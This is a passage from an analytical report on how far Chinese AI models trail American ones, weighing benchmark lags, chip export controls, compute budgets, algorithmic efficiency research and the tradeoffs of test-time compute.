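All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months "when you don't count Mythos", an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. It noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular composite of benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. A reply argued that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos, the gap was about six months.

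scaling01 put a number on this by estimating Mythos's score on Epoch AI's index and extending the Chinese trend until it reached the same level. At their recent pace, Moonshot and Z.ai would get there in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced the model. The trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. These are forecasts about an estimated score, so they are much less certain than the lags between released models. But a government that wants to know what its rival's laboratories can do, as opposed to what the public can buy, has to make some guess of this kind.

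### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot said it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five weeks earlier (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's "commanding lead" gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the gap could narrow to weeks. Some of the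 analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought the model also underscored the limits of the chip controls.

They had good evidence. K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol in a web design test run by the evaluator Arena. Only those two models scored higher than K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

scaling01 objected to the choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 measured either the handling of images or work as an agent. None measured hacking or the use of very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. The Artificial Analysis index, for its part, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On that index K3 was between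 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's broader one, scaling01's preliminary estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Epoch AI's later score for K3 supports the longer lag. It falls between the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, American models from February and March 2026, so K3 was a little under five months behind. The 90% interval runs from less than three months to more than five. K3 did worst in advanced mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model, and in hacking, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

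So a company that wanted a cheap coding assistant could reasonably say in July that China was a few weeks behind. That estimate doesn't apply to the abilities the US government cares most about. K3 was also only one release, and it was better than expected from the trend. scaling01's fitted lines put the lag at 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on Epoch AI's. The next few Chinese releases should show whether K3 was an outlier.

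### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The gap kept shrinking on at least one measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported that the figure had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages have the same weakness as Stanford's, and they give little information about the tests on which Chinese models do worst.

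In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put the lag at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's series, in which the lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. Zhang may have meant something broader than test scores, in which case neither of his figures is comparable with Epoch AI's.

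By late November, views of the gap had changed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described a debate about whether to count it in weeks or months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that new pressure on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai was late with its next flagship and that Moonshot feared its releases could take twice as long. The autumn estimates range from two months to nine, but the nine-month figure is a forecast, while the lower ones describe existing models.

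### Money or chips?

The difference in computing power is more than enough to explain the lag. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Under the formula from the previous section, a tenfold compute ratio produces a lag of about ten months. The Chinese companies' actual lag is shorter, so something must be making up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI thinks distillation contributes the most, narrowing the gap several-fold.

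Computing power and results are only loosely linked. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶, though it calls the second figure speculative. By these estimates, Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later, scored one point lower.

Epoch AI's comparison with Anthropic is also in dollars, so it doesn't distinguish a company that can't buy chips because nobody will sell them from one that has little money to spend. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Even without export rules, a company of that size could hardly have matched Anthropic's compute purchases. Companies also need money to hire researchers, and Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek,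 after adjusting for the cost of living.

The shortage of capital is easing faster than the shortage of chips. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July, and the company planned a second listing to raise more money. As Z.ai gets richer, more of its remaining disadvantage comes from limits on the chips it can buy.

Alibaba is a better test because it was never short of money. Lin Junyang, then technical head of its Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports him adding that OpenAI and others were putting vast resources into next-generation research, while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". If he is right, the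 shortage limits experiments most, since a company can't easily stop serving its customers. Speakers at the conference estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years.

Other Chinese researchers agree that chips matter but also see other problems. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful than Lin and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He wanted better chipmaking, but also wider use of AI by businesses and more long-term research. He said Chinese teams were expert at getting the most out of a few GPUs but lacked a "risk-taking spirit". Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, warned that the gap might be widening, though he attributed this to American companies holding back many of their models.

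In October China Daily quoted Tang again, this time saying that China had to catch up in chips, the basic design of AI models and the wider technology ecosystem. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in the same article that China's own chips run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each.

These people know their own operations, but they aren't neutral. A researcher who blames chips gives his employer an excuse and makes a case for state support. Lin's statement is still the most useful, because it describes how Alibaba divides its compute and doesn't depend on a view of the overall race.

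Some of the shortage may also be due to Chinese policy rather than American export controls. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips instead, eWeek reported.

China also spreads its compute thinly. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery business and a phone maker, while the American frontier consists largely of three companies. Gul considers this a strength because China could still compete if one company failed. But concentrating the same chips in fewer companies would allow larger training runs, and American rules don't prevent China from doing that.

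### Developers that can buy any chip

Companies outside China offer a rough check on how much the controls matter. Mistral, a French developer, can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, roughly level with a Claude model that was then more than six months old. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 by a company under export controls, scored 139.3, and the two models' error margins don't overlap.

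The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, since R1 was a reasoning model and Medium 3 was not. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model of March 2025 scored 136.5, within the margin of error of Mistral's result. Still, a company with unrestricted access to chips did no better than one with restricted access, and was about as far behind the frontier as Chinese developers usually are.

Mistral trails by half a year for reasons that have nothing to do with export rules, but that doesn't mean Chinese companies would trail without those rules. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have far more money than Mistral and might buy enormous numbers of chips if they could.

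Richer companies are a closer comparison for the Chinese giants. Meta has the money and the chips, yet Epoch AI scored its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, at 155.1, about the same as Anthropic's best public model from two months earlier. scaling01 found that even Google, which designs its own AI chips, had fallen behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index by July. A lag of a couple of months seems normal for a well-funded company that isn't in the lead.

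### How much of the lag the controls explain

Comparing the lag before and after the controls would help show whether they caused it, but Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect. Neither that series nor the broad measurements from 2026 show the lag clearly growing, so it counts as latency so far.

The controls may have had a large effect even though the lag has stayed steady. They may have slowed China about as much as distillation and the ordinary advantages of following sped it up. A follower can skip the approaches that failed, so it should be able to close a gap over time, and the controls' main effect may be that China hasn't done so on the broad indexes. Epoch AI has a simpler explanation. It tentatively guesses that the lag stayed about the same because the compute gap did, and it thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

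By the formula, the controls would account for about three months of the lag if the leading Chinese developers would otherwise have had twice as much compute, and about five months, or most of the lag, if they would have had three times as much. The controls would explain almost none of it if limited budgets and Beijing's own policy would have kept purchases at their current level anyway. In 2025, Z.ai was probably near the bottom of that range, while Alibaba, which had money to spend but no spare compute, was nearer the top.

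## How much can better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Chinese developers trail the leader by fewer months than their shortage of chips would suggest, and better algorithms may be part of the reason. Training methods improve so quickly that a modest cluster can achieve what required one of the world's largest clusters a few years earlier. But the leader can use most of those methods too, and on more chips, so better algorithms narrow the gap only if they help the rival more.

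### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If a method from 2025 gets the same test results as one from 2024 with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled in a year.

Much of the later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compares how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The authors began with a known relationship between a model's error, its size and its data:

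L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other constants come from fitting the equation to data. The paper assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data that grow by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted the models. It found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, close to the a = 3 used in the lag formula.

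*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by a single score drawn from 38 benchmarks rather than by text prediction. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, it uses families of Meta's Llama models that shared a training recipe but differed in size, which show how much extra compute alone raises the score. Frontier models improved faster than that, and the paper attributes the difference to better algorithms, which it estimates cut the compute needed to reach a given score sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, because the three Llama families yielded figures of four-, five- and twentyfold.

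A rival may care more about how fast the compute needed to repeat a capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the model that reached each score on the Artificial Analysis index with the least compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one commenter on the full post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The post gives an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Repeating a result should be easier than reaching it first, since followers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs.

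In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that algorithmic efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. If that is right and new methods spread immediately, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about seven months instead of ten. Seven months is within the range that most tests of Chinese models found.

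Some of this progress comes from better training text rather than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. This matters for a rival because chip rules don't restrict text. A well-funded Chinese company can pay people to filter documents or write solutions to hard problems, although it needs chips to generate text with models.

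### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates above that compare models across years share a weakness. Developers' compute grew over the same years, so if one method works better in larger training runs, its growing gains look like gains from a steady stream of new methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute algorithmic inventions save by training small models and removing the inventions one at a time. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the inventions together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects overlapped. Earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

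The researchers then trained models of several sizes to compare the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extended to the training runs of 2023, their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of this gain. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

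By these figures, the gain from the new methods more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's compute and both adopt the new methods at the same time. Measured by the compute the old methods would have needed for the same results, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to more than twentyfold. The gap in ability widens, but the lag need not change much, because the rival still needs only ten times its present compute to match the leader.

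A rival whose compute has stopped growing would be slowed more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms are useless below a certain amount of compute, but the real effect is probably milder. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, a rival with frozen compute and 1.6-fold progress would move at 19% of the leader's speed, instead of the 44% given earlier.

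| Source | What it measured | Yearly fall in the training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Repeating a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sum of individual inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
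| Patel and Han | Retraining at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |

The low estimates also have problems. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend across about five orders of magnitude. They also left out reasoning training, which by one estimate gave a tenfold gain alone. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress came mainly from scale. The case for some dependence on scale is good, but nobody has measured how strong that dependence is in models of the size that matters here.

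### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek publishes its methods in unusual detail, so we can estimate how much compute individual techniques save. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using every parameter on every token would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

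DeepSeek avoided most of that work with a mixture-of-experts design. Each of the model's main layers contains 256 small blocks, called "experts", and a router sends every token to eight of them. The model therefore uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the total to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighteenth of the full amount.

The true saving is much smaller than eighteenfold, because an ordinary model would not need 671 billion parameters to perform as well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that mixture of experts gives about a twofold gain. The design doesn't save memory, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it. At one byte each, V3's parameters need nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

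DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A chip such as the H800 can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, and the numbers take up half the memory. This at most halves the time spent on arithmetic, and the real saving is smaller because some steps need higher precision.

In V4, DeepSeek reduced the precision of the experts' parameters to 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that this saves memory on existing chips but doesn't raise their peak arithmetic speed, and that future chips could run such calculations a third more efficiently. A developer confined to older chips would miss that efficiency gain.

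A different method saves memory while the model is running. As a model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. V3 keeps one short, compressed list of numbers per token and expands it when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, enough to fit 15 times as many conversations into the same memory.

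V4 compresses the cache further by combining the entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed and 27% of the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek continued this work with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

These savings help most when a country is short of high-bandwidth memory, which the American rules restrict separately. They are also part of a wider fall in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold a year of that.

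### One training run and the research behind it

DeepSeek-V3's official training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure, which became famous as the price of the model, leaves out all earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report.

Ordinary scaling formulas largely explain how little compute DeepSeek-V3's training run used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied them to V3's design and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% less than DeepSeek reported.

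Epoch AI finds that AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. If DeepSeek-V3's experiments took four times as much compute as its final run, the two together would have cost about $28 million, excluding salaries. A company that copies a published method can skip some of the experiments, but it still has to pay for its own final run.

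DeepSeek increased its training compute despite its efficiency savings. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as V3 used. DeepSeek still judged the model to be three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

### Why both sides gain

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs need not close the gap between developers. Better efficiency lets smaller developers reach capabilities they previously couldn't afford (the "access effect"), but it also lets the largest developer reach new capabilities with the compute it already has (the "performance effect").

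Suppose the leader can use 9 units of compute for a training run and the rival 1 unit, and neither gets any more. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and both always use the newest methods. Reaching a certain capability with the methods of January 2027 takes 27 units.

| January | Units needed for the capability | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
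| 2028 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| 2029 | 3 | 81 | 9 |
| 2030 | 1 | 243 | 27 |

The leader gets the capability in 2028, and the rival gets it in 2030 with a ninth of the chips that the leader used. By then, the leader has nine times the effective compute that the capability requires. It has presumably found new capabilities that the rival won't reach until 2032, so the rival is still two years behind despite better algorithms.

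If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the rival does worse. For example, if its efficiency doubles each year while the leader's triples, it reaches the capability in late 2031, almost four years after the leader, and falls further behind with each later capability.

To match the leader through algorithms alone, the rival would need methods nine times as efficient as the leader's. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that requires a two-year lead in algorithms. At Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year, it requires a lead of more than 11 months.

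The rival does catch up if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. If 27 units of effective compute are enough to do a job perfectly, the leader can't do it any better with 243. A chip restriction would keep that capability from the rival for two years, and after that the leader's extra chips would only let it do the same job more often.

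Pilz and colleagues also assume in their basic model that everyone gets new methods at the same time. They point out that this is becoming less true. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

### Does a shortage of chips slow invention?

Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a shortage could also slow the rival's progress on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations used in the experiments and estimated the hardware's capacity.

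Many of the innovations took very little compute by current standards. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight GPUs, which a single H100 running at its peak would finish in about 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these, such as methods for splitting a model across a cluster, still require many chips at once.

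Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with compute capped at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. Barnett therefore concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

Counting only published experiments understates the compute needed to invent better algorithms, as Barnett acknowledges. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests in larger models and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. However, researchers under a compute cap would waste less compute.

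The compute needed to develop new algorithms is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical one will take 10²⁴ operations, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. China has far more chips than that, but 10²⁴ operations is almost a third of V3's final run, so a developer with V3's compute budget could run very few such experiments.

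People who consider large experiments the bottleneck are thinking of a different stage of research. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a method whose advantage appears only in large models. For example, reasoning training might have seemed useless on a model as weak as GPT-2.

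The Transformer fits both accounts. Researchers invented it using eight GPUs, but most of its value appeared in models that used vastly more compute. A shortage of chips therefore does little to stop researchers from having ideas, but it makes finding out which ones work at scale much harder. That fits Lin Junyang's complaint that serving Alibaba's customers leaves little compute for research.

A follower can avoid some of these large experiments because the leader's products show what works. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. In biology, a small academic team had only an outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but came close to matching it within seven months of its release. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard measure,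 compared with 90% for the original. So a shortage of large experiments should hurt a rival less when it is following than when it is trying to take the lead.

### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories efficient?

Some people think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. The mechanism is plausible. Epoch AI notes that a company with little compute has reason to risk trying unusual methods that could save a lot of it, while a company planning an enormous training run may stick to methods it trusts.

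To make up for the H800's slower links when training V3, DeepSeek wrote software that ran most of the communication between chips at the same time as computation. A company with full-speed links would have had less reason to write it.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is the best evidence that the company overcame its chip shortage. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks within months, using about a tenth of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. However, Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess and suspects that distillation may have contributed to R1's results.

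Most of DeepSeek's efficiency came from techniques that others developed. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, DeepSeek developed five, and even that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. For V4, DeepSeek adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that outside researchers published in 2024. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, neither of which was short of chips.

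A company that is short of money has reason to save compute even without export controls. The controls probably did lead DeepSeek's engineers to work on problems such as slow links between chips. But most of the savings that researchers have measured individually are twofold or less, and they overlap, so the controls are unlikely to have prompted enough invention to make up for a tenfold shortage.

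DeepSeek published much of whatever scarcity led it to develop. American companies follow the research literature and can apply Chinese methods to many more chips. The leading American laboratories now publish little, so Chinese companies have to reconstruct their methods from hints, from researchers who change jobs and from the behaviour of the finished models.

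## Does test-time compute help or hurt the side with fewer chips?

A developer can also make up for a weaker model with more test-time compute, which is the compute used to produce each answer. This lets a country with few chips solve some problems its models would otherwise fail, though it waits longer for the answers. But chips working on a hard problem can't do other work, so the country also gets fewer answers in total.

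### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way is to let a reasoning model write more before it answers. Another is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and pick the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, a hundred attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, a thousand give 63%, and ten thousand make it almost certain. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that something can recognise the right answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but picking the best of a thousand business plans is much harder. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let American models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert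 knowledge. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't.

The best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the problem is. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a Google model on competition mathematics. It did best on easy questions by revising one answer repeatedly, while hard questions often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the mix by difficulty beat picking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

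Agents can use much more compute, because they run commands, look at the results and try again for hours. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours for each of 25 tasks to speed up AI software or reduce its memory use. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best result during the second half of the run. The median gain in that half was only about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

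### Running a smaller model for longer

Suppose a developer can either train a model M times as large or keep the smaller one and spend the savings on longer answers. The larger model costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run per token. With the same total compute, the developer can therefore multiply the smaller model's compute per answer by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number in its training data. (The 3 is there because training takes three times as many operations per token as generation.)

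Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times as large. The formula gives the smaller model about 258 times as much compute per answer when use is light (R = 0.16), but only 16 times as much when use is heavy (R = 22). The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions when use was light, while the larger one did better on hard questions or when use was heavy. More test-time compute barely improved results on the hardest questions.

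A laboratory with few chips can gain a lot by running a modest model for longer on a few chosen problems, but a company with millions of users gains much less because it has to pay for longer answers every time.

Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 study for Epoch AI estimated that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute to run the model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar tradeoff in newer data. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The models with less training therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives a figure of about 25. The increase in arithmetic may be smaller, because a smaller model does less work per token.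 If the weaker model has a third of the parameters, 14 times the tokens requires nearly five times the arithmetic.

Some results look far more favourable to small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test by using more test-time compute. A seven-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two such tests. But these were competition problems, which need much less background knowledge than tasks such as repairing a large piece of software.

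More compute also stops helping beyond a certain point, which comes sooner on some tests than others. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much six American models improved when given much more compute than usual.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
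| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budgets for software tasks grew much less than the others, which partly explains the small gains there. Gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. The researchers tested no Chinese models, but CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5. If V4 Pro also levels off early, DeepSeek can't use longer runs to catch up on the hardest problems.

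An agent with a weak strategy can also waste a large compute budget. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that try to improve other models. On a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra compute to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

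### One hard problem or a million ordinary tasks

A chip shortage can add latency in the literal sense by making the answer to a single problem arrive later. The leader can also use its extra chips to get an answer faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of them at Huawei, found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that several parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast as one long chain of reasoning. The long chain used fewer tokens, but a model has to write them one after another.

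Some work can't be split up this way. Hu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra either one long run or four runs a quarter as long, with the same total GPU time. On small software routines, the best of the four short runs did about as well as the long one. On complete training or serving systems, the best short run reached only 77% of the long run's performance. A country with few chips can do one such long run as easily as a country with many, and it gets the result on the same day if its agent is as good and its chips are as fast.

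The difference appears when each side has many things to do. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips for running agents, the rival has 10,000, and both use the same model. Each agent occupies one chip. (In practice agents share chips, which changes the totals but not the ratio.)

| Job | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working for 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| One hard problem needing 1,000 day-long attempts | 1 day, with 1% of its chips | 1 day, with 10% of its chips |
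| One very hard problem needing 50,000 day-long attempts | 1 day, with half its chips | 5 days, with all its chips |
| 100 very hard problems | 50 days | 500 days |
| Ordinary day-long tasks finished in a year | 36.5 million | 3.65 million |

Both sides have enough compute to solve a problem that needs a thousand attempts. If the rival stops all its other work, it can also solve one very hard problem only four days later than the leader. But it solves only ten such problems in the time the leader takes to solve a hundred.

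The shortage causes latency for one problem and delay for a steady stream of work. If 100,000 useful tasks arrive each day, the leader keeps up, while the rival's backlog grows by 90,000 a day. The rival can do the most valuable tasks first, so it loses less than nine-tenths of the benefit. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* uses the same basic arithmetic, in which a developer with twice the compute for running a model can run twice as many copies and get twice the output.

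The ratio gets worse if the rival uses test-time compute to make up for a weaker model. If its model needs four times as much compute per task, its 10,000 chips finish only 2,500 tasks a day, a fortieth of the leader's total, though it may match the leader on any one of those tasks.

### Why training needs generated answers

A shortage of chips for running models also slows the training of the next model. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Every attempt, including the failures, uses chip time.

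How much compute this takes depends mainly on the length of the attempts. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters, like V4 Pro, makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 practice problems. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, generating the answers takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or roughly a thousandth of the compute used in V4 Pro's main training run. For long agent tasks with a million tokens per attempt, it takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or about 6% of that run.

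The share of chip time is larger because chips are often idle during text generation while data arrives from memory. If chips run at 10% of peak speed when generating text and 40% in the main training run, the million-token attempts take about a quarter as much chip time as that run. The developer then needs more compute to adjust the parameters.

Scoring an agent's work can also take a lot of compute. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had one H100 to develop its solution, and the researchers used seven more to test what it submitted. A developer training a model on tasks like this would need chips for the tests as well as for the model.

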